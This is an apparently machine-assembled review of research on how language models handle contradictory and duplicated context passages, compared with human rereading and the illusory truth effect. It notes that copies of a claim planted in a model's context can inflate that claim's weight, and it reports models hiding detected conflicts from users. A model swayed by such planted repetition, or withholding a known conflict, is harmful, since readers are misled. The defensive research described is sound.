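The best answer to the question about Xaltruvia is that the text contradicts itself. Kurfalı and Östling analyzed written answers from ten models, which rarely gave this answer. On average, 83 percent of answers gave one name, 14 percent gave more than one, and 3 percent declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma-2-9B gave a single name 98 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-32B did so least often, at 65 percent.

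Two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did much better in a trial with 50 texts. They consistently detected the contradiction and usually did not choose between the conflicting claims. The researchers left both out of the full experiment, partly to save money, so the published averages may understate how well commercial models perform.

In their 2026 talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling use "conflict blindness" to mean giving one answer without revealing that the context contains an incompatible one. They distinguish it from hallucination, because part of the context does support the answer. A faithfulness checker that looks only for a supporting passage would therefore miss it.

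In a follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) put two conflicting names into collections of news articles. One article might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and another might name John Ashwren. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2, on articles in five languages. In 2,400 queries with two-language collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 never mentioned both names. With 25,000 words, it mentioned both 13 times.

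These queries ended with the instruction "Answer with only the full name", which discourages any mention of a conflict. The researchers reran part of the experiment without that instruction. The table shows how many answers out of 3,000 mentioned both names, and includes collections in a single language.

| Model and length of text | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
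| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

Removing the short sentence that required a particular format raised the share of GPT-5.2's answers that gave both names from almost zero to 37 percent. Many of the earlier omissions must therefore have come from following the format, which a user who asks for only a name might reasonably expect the model to do. But the model still left out one of the names in 63 percent of its answers, even though it could choose the format and had only 1,000 words to read.

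The reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting, so these figures may understate what they can do. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which leading models found about 60 percent of inserted contradictions when asked to look for them. Their own experiment varied the language of the two names but not the number of copies. Most models tended to ignore information in Russian when information in another language contradicted it, although the answer depended on language in at most 10 percent of cases.

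A model can also detect a conflict and leave it out of its answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested this with texts that contradicted what models had learned in training. Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Gemini and two open models flagged it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude did the opposite. More reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will learn about a conflict, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will detect one either. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), open models trained to reason detected contradictory premises in logic problems more often than other models, but still far from reliably.

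### A majority of sources or a repeated text

A model that follows a claim that appears twice may be following the majority of its sources, which can be sensible, or it may be responding to the repeated text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other things. The tables in a pair differed in one value, such as a person's date of birth. They then asked the models for that value in a multiple-choice question.

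Neither value was more believable than the other, since the models chose the altered value about as often as the original when the tables had no source labels. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a civil registry and a social media user, and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. For example, if labels raised the probability of the registry's date from 50 to 65 percent, the preference for the registry was 15 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first or second table would cancel out.

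All 13 models favored a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The researchers could then test whether repetition would overturn this preference.

The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media and added support for that claim in three ways. The last column gives the average shift in preference, in percentage points, from the baseline of one user and one table.

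| Support for the social media claim | Users | Tables making the claim | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

With two users and two tables, every model switched to the social media claim. The 6.17 result rules out majority bias, a tendency to side with the greater number of sources, as the main explanation. In that version, the claim had the same two supporters but the table appeared only once, and the models still preferred the government. Giving the same user's table twice had almost the full effect, although it added no supporter.

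By a rough estimate from these figures, repeating the table has at least four times the effect of adding a second user. A second table adds about 30 points with one user and 28 with two, while a second user adds about 6 points with one table and 4 with two.

Labels in the headings had changed the models' answers throughout the study, so the models were clearly using the headings and are unlikely to have overlooked the second name there. Giving little weight to a second anonymous user may be reasonable, since that user could easily have copied the first. That would justify the small shift when two names appeared above one table, but not the large shift when the same user supplied a table twice.

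The models also mostly favored a repeated table with no source over a single table that had one. The effect of repetition was strongest when neither table had a source, so source labels did partly counteract it.

*Whose Facts Win?* tested a narrow situation in which the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In the repetition tests, they also couldn't say that the sources disagreed. In a separate test of the source preferences, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent even when the tables had no labels and nothing favored either one. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest probability, 59 percent. So the forced choice wasn't the only reason these models picked a side.

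The models were also small or mid-sized and date from 2024 and 2025, and the two values were always equally plausible. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* showed that repetition doesn't always change an answer. Repetition probably matters less when a model has good grounds for its answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repetition still had some influence when the context already contained evidence on both sides, but less than when only the model's prior knowledge contradicted the repeated claim.

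### When nothing contradicts the copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) studied the simpler case in which every report makes the same claim. They gave four models news reports from invented outlets and asked whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. The table shows the percentage of these claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
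|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Two extra copies made the two small models accept claims much more often. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost everything after reading it once. All four models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so repetition made the models more likely to accept claims but no better at distinguishing true ones from false ones.

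Adding more copies sometimes lowered acceptance, which fell to 44 percent for Llama 3.2 and 50 percent for phi4 with ten copies. Part of phi4's drop came from answers that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. If three copies count as one report, the model should have accepted about 64 percent of the claims, as it did with one report, but it accepted none. The note may have led the model to distrust the claim. When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as an answer, the gap nearly disappeared. The model accepted 11 percent of the claims with one report and none with the note, and was unsure about the rest. So the forced choice between true and false probably exaggerated the overreaction.

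The outlets also mattered. When the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Schuster and colleagues, whose models, including Llama-3.2-3B, followed a table that one user had supplied twice. The difference in tasks may explain this, though neither study tested it. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study had to choose between two values, where even a slight preference can decide the answer, while those in the news experiment had to judge whether a single claim was true.

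Different wording can make related reports look like separate evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when given three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36 percent when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a similar problem in medicine, where researchers often publish several papers about one clinical trial. Reviewers of medical evidence normally count trials rather than papers. The models gave too much credit to additional papers from the same trial, even when they could recognize the connection.

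### Reducing the influence of copies

If a model has repetition bias, anyone who can place copies of a claim in its context can increase the weight the model gives that claim without adding evidence. This can also happen unintentionally, because news outlets often reprint the same story. Metales and colleagues sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because many of the matching articles were not in the sample.

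The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to roughly the preferences it had without repetition.

Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as an unchanged copy gave when each table appeared once. A smaller part of the training kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. They used newspapers and private individuals as the sources in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing. The table shows the results in percentage points, with an added instruction to consider the credibility of the sources.

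| Comparison | Shift from repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The bias fell by 79.2 percent in the first comparison and 78.3 percent in the second. Part of the improvement came from the added instruction, so training alone would presumably have reduced the bias less. The model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for government information over unsourced information. The training examples repeated whole tables exactly, and nobody knows whether the benefit extends to paraphrases, longer documents or larger models.

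Software can instead remove the copies before the model receives them. Metales and colleagues grouped near-identical articles and gave the model one from each group. In a test with invented claims inserted into real news, phi4 accepted 9 percent of copied false claims, down from between 57 and 67 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 had a similar drop in accepting copied false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

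The filter depends on finding the copies. Comparing wording identified 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but no articles that a language model had reworded. Another method, which checked whether a later report named people and places missing from the earlier one, caught most of the reworded articles but only 17 percent of those that journalists had based on a shared source. Filtering can also discard a similar report that contains one important new fact.

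Labeling text with its original source keeps all the text and leaves the model to weigh it. This helps only if the labels are correct and the model uses them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the context confirms that the evidence came from that source.

### Tests on newer models

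No one seems to have published a repeat of the three-way test by Schuster and colleagues on the leading reasoning models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested how four recent commercial models combine related reports. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each issued three reports. The prompt gave how often a report was right, which reports shared a source, and how strongly their errors were related. The models had to give the probability that the answer was yes.

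The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source were worth to each model.

| | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.702 | 1.274 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.700 | 1.274 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.702 | 1.275 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.640 | 2.177 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.672 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol, both reasoning at low effort, were almost exactly right. Haiku, with reasoning turned off, gave the related reports too much weight. Even when the three reports were identical in content, it counted them as 2.9 reports instead of one. Starting from even odds, with one source, that would give a probability of about 86 percent instead of the correct 65 percent. Luna, also without reasoning, moved too little from its starting probability. The models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the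 difference.

This is strong evidence that some current models can weigh copies correctly when the prompt states exactly how the reports are related. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary documents, which rarely state how their errors are correlated. A model that can do the calculation may still fail to notice that two web pages come from one press release.

The same experiment tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. This was the right rule when the reports were complete copies, and it made Haiku's probabilities more accurate. But when the reports shared a source label and were otherwise independent, the instruction made Haiku's probabilities less accurate by about the same amount. Opus and Sol also followed it in that case, discarding good evidence, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points.

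## Experiments on people who reread

Psychologists have studied rereading for decades, and their results suggest what a second copy of a text might do for a model. In most of these experiments, people can't see the text during the test, so the results measure what they remember. Others examine how people understand a text they can still see. These are usually the better comparison for a model answering from its context, because the model still has the source when it writes.

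### What readers remember after a second reading

Meiri and Berzak (2024), in *Déjà Vu*, cite a survey in which 84 percent of US college students listed rereading among their study methods. Callender and McDaniel (2009), in *The limited benefits of rereading educational texts*, tested whether the method works. In four experiments, people read a textbook chapter or a *Scientific American* article either once or twice in a row, knowing they had to learn it. They then answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions and wrote summaries. With a few exceptions, reading twice did not significantly improve the scores of either good or poor readers.

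The second reading may still have produced a small gain, which experiments like these can miss, but they would have been unlikely to miss a large one four times.

The psychologist Katherine Rawson (2012) did find a benefit in a similar experiment. According to *Online Studying and Restudying Text Versus Video*, by MacLeod, Bianchi and MacLeod, she used reading times to argue that participants in the 2009 experiments had probably skimmed the second time. Phillips and colleagues (2016) found no benefit and had another explanation. They occasionally interrupted people to ask whether their minds were on the text, and found that attention drifted more during the second reading. Both explanations could be right, and in both the problem is the reader's effort rather than rereading itself.

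MacLeod and colleagues ran their own experiment with 385 students, who studied a short lecture twice as a text, twice as a video, or once in each form. Reading the text twice led to the best test scores, and these students spent about as long on the second reading as on the first. However, the researchers had excluded 66 people who finished the session in under 15 minutes, which probably removed many of the skimmers. Everyone studied the material twice, so the experiment can't show how much the second reading added.

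The timing of the second reading matters as well. Rawson and Kintsch (2005) had undergraduates read a 1,730-word text about carbon sequestration once, twice in a row, or twice with a week between. Some took a test straight after their last reading and others two days later. On the immediate test, students who read twice in a row did better than those who read once, but students who waited a week between readings did not. On the test two days later, the students who waited did better than both other groups. The advantage of waiting was 0.73 standard deviations in recall and 0.53 in comprehension.

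One explanation is that readers who return after a week have to recall the first reading, which strengthens their memory of it. Those who reread immediately have nothing to recall because the text is still fresh. Students who waited also spent longer on the second reading, so they may simply have put in more effort.

A longer gap between readings doesn't always improve memory. *Distributed rereading can hurt the spacing effect in text memory* (2008) tested people two days after their second reading. Those who had waited four days between readings remembered more than those who had reread immediately, but a gap of three and a half weeks did not give the same advantage. In a review of 317 experiments on spaced learning, most of them not about rereading, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) found that the best gap grows with the time until the test.

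Another way to make a second reading less repetitive is to read a different text on the same subject. Seban, Urban and Sikl (2025), in *Comparing the effectiveness of multiple text reading and rereading on knowledge retention*, compared this with rereading and with a single reading in 186 psychology students. After a day, students who had read several texts and students who had reread one did about equally well, and both did slightly better than those who had read once. After a week, the students who had read several texts did best, followed by those who had reread. With three reading methods and two test dates, each group had only about 31 students, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

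Retelling a text before rereading it may also help. Shanahan (2022), in *Don't Confuse Reading Comprehension and Learning to Read (and to Reread)*, describes a 1989 experiment in which rereading alone did not improve elementary school students' comprehension, but retelling the text between the two readings did. He suggests that retelling showed the children what they had missed and gave the second reading a purpose.

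### Rereading with a question in mind

Meiri and Berzak's experiment is closer to question answering from a document. They tracked the eye movements of 360 adults as they each read ten newspaper articles, one paragraph at a time. After each paragraph, the reader answered a multiple-choice question without being able to look back. The participants then reread two of the articles, with a new question for each paragraph. Half the participants always saw the question before the paragraph, and the other half saw it only afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

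| When readers saw the question | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the paragraph | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Before the paragraph | 86.9 | 90.5 |

Rereading cut errors by about 15 percent when people saw the question after the text and 27 percent when they saw it before. The repeated articles always came last, so some of the improvement could be due to practice with the task. Still, people got more answers right while reading faster and skipping more words, so a quicker second reading isn't necessarily a worse one. The texts were much shorter than a textbook chapter and the test followed within seconds, which may be why rereading helped here and mostly didn't in the 2009 experiments.

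Knowing the question in advance added 5.7 points on a first reading, about twice the 2.9 points that a second reading added for people who didn't know the question.

The eye movements suggest that readers used both the question and what they remembered to decide where to slow down. On the second reading, people who knew the question sped up everywhere, but they saved more time on the text that didn't contain the answer. They saved still more if the question from their first reading had depended on the same part of the paragraph.

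### Looking back at a text in view

People also reread without starting over. About 10 to 15 percent of eye movements during reading go backward, often by only a few words. *Don’t Believe What You Read (Only Once)* (Schotter, Tran and Rayner, 2014) tested whether these movements help by replacing each word with a row of x's as soon as the reader's eyes moved past it. Readers could still look back, but they saw only the x's. They understood the masked sentences less well than ordinary ones, and the loss was similar for ambiguous and straightforward sentences.

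When the 40 students in the experiment read normally, their comprehension was about the same whether or not they looked back. Mikulak (2014), in *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once*, a university news release about the experiment, suggests this is because people look back when they have failed to understand something, and looking back fills the gap. If so, comparing sentences that people did and didn't reread would hide the benefit of rereading, because the reread sentences are the ones that caused trouble. The masking experiment is therefore better evidence.

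But some of the loss may have come from words that people never read. Sturt and Kwon (2018), in *Processing Information During Regressions*, point out that readers sometimes skip a word by accident, and the mask also stopped them from going back for it.

Sturt and Kwon tested more directly what people take in when they look back. Their 60 participants read sentences such as "There was an old house that John had ridden". In one version, software changed "house" to "horse" just before the reader reached "ridden". Readers still found the sentence odd at first, because they remembered "house". But they recovered more easily than when "house" stayed on the screen, so they must have looked back, taken in "horse" and used it to make sense of the sentence.

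Sturt and Kwon describe an earlier experiment by Booth and Weger, which shows that this correction depends on which words people reread. The sentence began "After you clean the table", and "clean" changed to "paint" as the reader's eyes moved back. People's final understanding matched the new version only if they had looked at the changed word again.

Looking back might also help just by giving the reader more time to think. *Regressions during Reading*, a review of this research, contrasts this explanation with the more common one, that people go back to correct a misreading. For example, most readers of "Because Ed drinks vodka is everywhere in the house" first take vodka to be what Ed drinks, then have to reinterpret it as the start of a new clause when they reach "is everywhere".

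Mitchell and colleagues, whose work Sturt and Kwon also discuss, found that readers of such sentences tended to look at the words that would help them recover. Readers who only wanted more time wouldn't need to look there, although their first backward movement usually landed on the words just before the ones they were reading. The masking experiment also suggests that time isn't the whole explanation, since the x's didn't stop anyone from pausing.

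Rereading doesn't always correct the misreading. Christianson and colleagues (2017) found no relationship between rereading sentences of this kind and understanding them correctly. Readers may sometimes look back to confirm a wrong interpretation they have already settled on.

People also differ in how much they look back. According to *Regressive Saccades During Reading*, a study by Hyönä and colleagues divided competent readers into four groups by their eye movements, and only one group looked back often. That group appeared to write the best summaries, but it also had the highest working memory span, which could explain the result. In *Comprehension demands modulate re-reading, but not first-pass reading behavior*, Weiss and Kretzschmar (2018) found that readers changed how they reread when a task required a different level of understanding, but their first reading stayed much the same.

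### How well readers judge their own understanding

Rereading can give people a better idea of which texts they have understood. Rawson, Dunlosky and Thiede (2000), in *The rereading effect*, had people read several texts once or twice, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test. The ratings matched the test scores more closely among people who had read twice. The researchers measured the match with a statistic called gamma, which compares the texts two at a time:

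gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in which the text with the higher rating also had the higher score, and D is the number in which it had the lower score. For rereaders, the median gamma was 0.60, meaning the ratings ordered about 80 percent of these pairs correctly. Guessing would order half of them correctly and give a gamma of zero.

In the experiment by Seban and colleagues, however, rereaders became more confident with each reading and overestimated how much they knew, especially when they were tested a day later. People who had read several texts on the subject underestimated how much they knew. Rereaders can be overconfident and still have a high gamma, because gamma measures only whether people rank the texts correctly. Suppose a student expects to score 90, 80 and 70 percent on three texts and actually scores 70, 60 and 50. The ranking is perfect, so gamma is 1,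 but every prediction is 20 points too high.

Rereading may therefore help students choose which chapter to study next but also make them too willing to stop studying. Experiments on repetition in models have mostly scored the answers rather than the models' confidence in them, so it isn't clear whether a second copy of the text has either effect on a model.

### Why repeated statements seem truer

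Repetition also affects whether people believe what they read. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, over several sessions. The students rated repeated statements as more likely to be true each time, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies. Repeated statements were rated as truer than new ones, by 0.53 standard deviations. When the researchers compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, the increase was 0.39 standard deviations.

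Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) updated this with 182 studies and 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for small studies with weak or negative results that seemed to be missing from the literature. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64 percent of new ones, compared with 50 percent if repetition made no difference. The effect didn't differ significantly between true and false statements, or between exact repetition and rewording, although few studies tested rewording.

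The effect of repetition depended more on what people did or were told when they first encountered a statement. The table shows the effect in standard deviations.

| First exposure to the statement | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard it | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| No information about whether it was true | 0.43 |
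| Information that it was false | −0.18 |

When people judged truth at the start, the effect shrank so much that it was no longer clearly different from zero. Information that a statement was false, such as a correction or a sign that its source was unreliable, reversed the effect, so repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. However, labels marking a statement as false had no dependable effect. These averages come from different sets of studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, also found that repetition made advertising claims seem truer, except when people focused on accuracy.

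In the meta-analysis, a general warning that some statements were false made no significant difference, whether people got it before they first read the statements or before they rated them. Apparently, having people check each claim helps, but just telling them to be careful doesn't.

The usual explanation is fluency, or ease of processing. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyzed reading and response times and found that repetition made people read questions faster and lean toward answering "true". Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, so the statement seems to fit better with what people know.

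Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition could make statements more believable even to people whose knowledge contradicted them. They proposed that people rely on fluency first and use their knowledge only when fluency isn't enough to decide. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this order, since data from two new experiments with 324 people fit a knowledge-first model better than a fluency-first one. Both accounts allow repetition to influence people who don't know or can't recall the answer. Udry and Barber conclude in their review, *The illusory truth effect* (2024), that repetition can increase belief even in implausible claims, though Ye and colleagues note that it doesn't reliably do so for extremely implausible ones.

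*Illusory truth effect*, an EBSCO reference article, describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. Perceived truth rose most the second time people encountered a statement, and later repetitions added little.

It can also be reasonable to believe a statement more after it is repeated. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that doing so makes people's beliefs more accurate when a source is usually truthful but sometimes makes errors. But, as with the visitors' reports about the museum's closing time, this applies only if the second statement could have differed from the first.

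### How far the comparison with models holds

People and models are most alike in how they first take in a text, since both meet early words before the later ones that may change their meaning. A reader who reaches "is everywhere" can go back to "vodka" and read it differently. A model under causal attention can do something similar at the second copy of "vodka", where it has access to the whole sentence. For both, a second pass can improve understanding even if nothing has been forgotten.

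When looking back works, a reader replaces the earlier interpretation with a better one, whereas a model keeps its encoding of the first copy in the KV cache and adds another. Booth and Weger's readers who looked again at the word that had changed from "clean" to "paint" thought that the table needed painting. A model that received "After you clean the table" and then "After you paint the table" would have both versions in its context and would need to resolve the contradiction.

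A model's attention to earlier text also differs from a person's looking back. The model only retrieves the encoding it stored the first time, whereas a person who returns to a word reads it again with everything they have learned since.

Students benefit from rereading after a week partly because they have forgotten some of the text, but a Transformer's KV cache doesn't fade. The first copy is still there in full when the model processes the second, and waiting a week between the copies would change nothing. Other text between them could matter, but only because it gives the model more to sort through and puts the first copy further away. The findings on spacing therefore don't show where to put a second copy. Recurrent models are more like human memory because they have to discard information as they process text, though they lose it because space is limited, not because time has passed.

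In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested people and models on the same kind of repetition. Forty people classified words as living or nonliving, and each word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between repetitions. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds, and their accuracy rose from 92.3 to 97.1 percent. They sped up less when the gap between repetitions was longer, as we would expect if memory fades.

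The researchers gave the task to 15 small open models and measured how strongly each favored the right answer over the wrong one. Repetition helped all seven base models, and the gap made no difference. Among the eight models further trained to follow instructions, the benefit usually shrank with a longer gap, and two ended up favoring the right answer less than they had at first. The earlier words were still in the context, so the models must have been using them differently, though the result can look like forgetting.

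Most of the models' benefit also depended on their earlier answers. The context contained each word with the model's previous classification of it. When Ren and Wang removed the classifications but left the words, the base models kept only about 15 percent of the benefit, and seven of the eight instruction-trained models did worse than on the first occurrence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rereading a document, where a model has no earlier answer to copy. People may have remembered their earlier answers too, but the researchers couldn't remove those.

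Seeing the question first helps people more reliably than it helps models. Meiri and Berzak's readers did better when they saw the question before the text, but putting it before a passage or an image often doesn't help a model and sometimes hurts. One reason may be that a person can remember a short question while reading a paragraph, while a model may give too little attention to a question far back in the input. Repeating the full input avoids this because the question appears again at the end.

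People pay attention selectively when they reread. They can slow down at the part they need, which makes rereading efficient, but it can fail when they skim and let their minds wander. A model processes every token of a second copy, however familiar the text is, so the fact that many students don't benefit from rereading a chapter is no reason to expect a second copy to fail in a model. But a model also can't save computation by skipping what it doesn't need, and it may still give the right passage too little weight.

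Repeating only part of the text is closer to how people look back, except that software usually chooses the part. The version that repeats the most surprising words chooses differently from a person trying to answer a question. Meiri and Berzak found that rare, long or unexpected words slowed people down less on a second reading. In recitation the model chooses what to repeat, as schoolchildren did in the retelling that helped them. But the children then went back to the original text, while a model usually goes straight from reciting to answering, without a fresh reading that might reveal mistakes in what it recited.

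Familiarity can influence people and models even when they aren't judging whether something is true. In another experiment, Ren and Wang asked 38 people to fill a blank in sentences that many words could complete. People supplied a particular word 11.2 percent of the time when they hadn't seen it earlier, 28.4 percent after reading it once in another sentence, and 41.7 percent after reading it three times. All the models also became more likely to produce a repeated word. Repetition alone made the word more likely, because the sentence with the blank gave it no extra support.

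The illusory truth effect resembles repetition bias in models, but it probably has a different cause. A person usually sees a statement, forgets some of the details, and finds it easier to read the next time. A model has all the copies available at once, and they can outweigh a correction by taking up more of its attention. Repeated text becomes easier for a model to predict, which is a little like a person finding it easier to read, but nobody has shown that models treat this ease as evidence of truth. The sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, because the human studies mostly measured ratings of single statements, while many of the model experiments made the model choose between contradictory ones.

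People who judge each statement when they first read it avoid most of the effect, so a model might also be less influenced by copies of a claim if it assessed the claim before receiving them. Testing this would require software that supplies the documents one at a time and has the model write its assessment after each. An instruction at the top of an ordinary prompt wouldn't be enough, because the model writes nothing until it has processed every copy.

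## Evidence from retrieval systems and chatbots in use

In most laboratory tests, researchers decide which passages a model receives, where each one goes and how often it appears. In a working system, search software determines all of this, and the results often include distracting passages. An effect that is large in the laboratory can therefore be small in practice.

### Position when the passages come from a search

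In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of passage position, using passages that search software had retrieved for 500 questions from each of three public collections. To measure how misleading a passage was, they gave a model only that passage and told it to decline if the answer wasn't there. They called the probability that it answered anyway the passage's "distracting effect". Passages above 0.8 were classed as hard distractors and those below 0.2 as weak ones.

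The first experiment was a controlled test with five passages, of which one held the answer and the other four were weak distractors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, when the question came after the passages.

| Hard distractor | Answer first | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
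| In third place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In fifth place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Without a hard distractor, moving the right passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The distractor lowered accuracy more when it was in fifth place, which was also where the right passage helped most.

This matters because software has to use its search ranking to choose which passage gets the best place, and that ranking can be wrong. Suppose it retrieves five passages for the visitor asking about last entry in January. It ranks the museum's notice first and a page about another Harbour Museum, with last entry at 5:15, second. Pages on parking, the café and the harbour's history follow. Qwen did best with the answer in fifth place and next best with it in first, so the software puts the top-ranked notice fifth and the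 second-ranked page first. This gives the most misleading page the second-best place. If the search had ranked these two pages the other way round, the page about the wrong museum would have had the best place.

Search results often mix relevant and misleading passages. With search based on embeddings, the top ten passages included at least one hard distractor for more than 60 percent of the questions. The better search methods retrieved more of both relevant and misleading passages.

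Cuconasu and colleagues then gave four open models the top five passages in different orders, two of which were based on the models' known preferences for certain positions. No order did significantly better than a random one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the four models, accuracy stayed between 74.3 and 75.5 percent.

The position of passages may still matter slightly. Keeping them in search-rank order, which puts the top-ranked one farthest from the question, gave the lowest or joint lowest score for all four models. Reversing the order added 2.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, but at most 0.5 for the two larger Llama models. Reversing a list is easy, so it is worth trying, but there is little reason to expect a large gain.

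The same reasoning applies to copying the top-ranked passage to the end of the context, although Cuconasu and colleagues didn't test this. If the search has ranked a misleading passage first, copying it would give it a better position and more weight.

### How often retrieved passages repeat each other

The amount of duplication measured depends heavily on the collection. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that only 0.16 percent of 22.2 million passages in a set of public search benchmarks were exact copies. In a test of 327 searches, exact copies made up less than 0.1 percent of the results. People had already cleaned these collections, so a company's own files probably contain more. The study also included a small collection built to resemble such files, which combined successive versions of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers with questions and answers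 from a web forum. Of its 1,526 passages, 143 (about 9 percent) were exact copies.

The study reports a much higher figure for chatbot conversations, where removing repeated text saved 80 percent of the tokens. But software resends the whole conversation so far with each request, and the figure counts the earlier messages every time. Each request contains those messages only once, so the figure doesn't mean that the model sees most of its context several times.

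A system can also create duplicates by combining two search methods. The study cites research in which keyword search and embedding search shared 32.4 percent of their top ten results on Natural Questions. If software joins the two lists without removing duplicates, about three passages will appear twice. These passages are more likely than most to be relevant because both methods found them, but a misleading passage that resembles the question could also appear in both lists.

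Exact matching misses much of the repetition. Among 13,197 messages that people had sent to chatbots, it identified 5.8 percent as duplicates, while a method that also catches close matches identified 31.3 percent. The ratio may differ for retrieved passages, but many RAG systems create partial copies by design. They cut documents into overlapping chunks so that a sentence near a boundary keeps its context. If each chunk has 400 tokens and shares 100 with the next, the system stores about a third more text than the original. No two chunks are identical, so an exact filter removes none of the repeated text.

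*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* tested looser filters. One that compared the people, places and other named things in each chunk shrank the index by 25 to 36 percent with little loss in search quality. The study did not measure the answers a model would give from the search results.

### What happens when software removes the copies

The study of exact copies compared answers before and after removing the copies. It tested several commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and used five models to judge whether each pair of answers differed materially. In one test, removal cut the retrieved text by 14 percent. In the other, passages had an average of 3.5 copies each, and removal cut the text by 72 percent. Differences that most judges called material then went through human review. After that review, the upper end of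 the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of answers that changed materially was below 5 percent for every model tested, in both tests.

So deleting even a large number of exact copies seldom changed an answer much. This fits the small effects in controlled tests that duplicated a passage without adding a contradiction. However, the author works for a company that makes deduplication software. The human reviewers also checked only the pairs the judges had flagged, so their review could only lower the number of material differences. And because the judges compared the answers with each other, we can't tell from the result which answers were more faithful to the sources.

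The result also says little about repetition bias. Testing for that would require conflicting passages, with more copies of one than of another.

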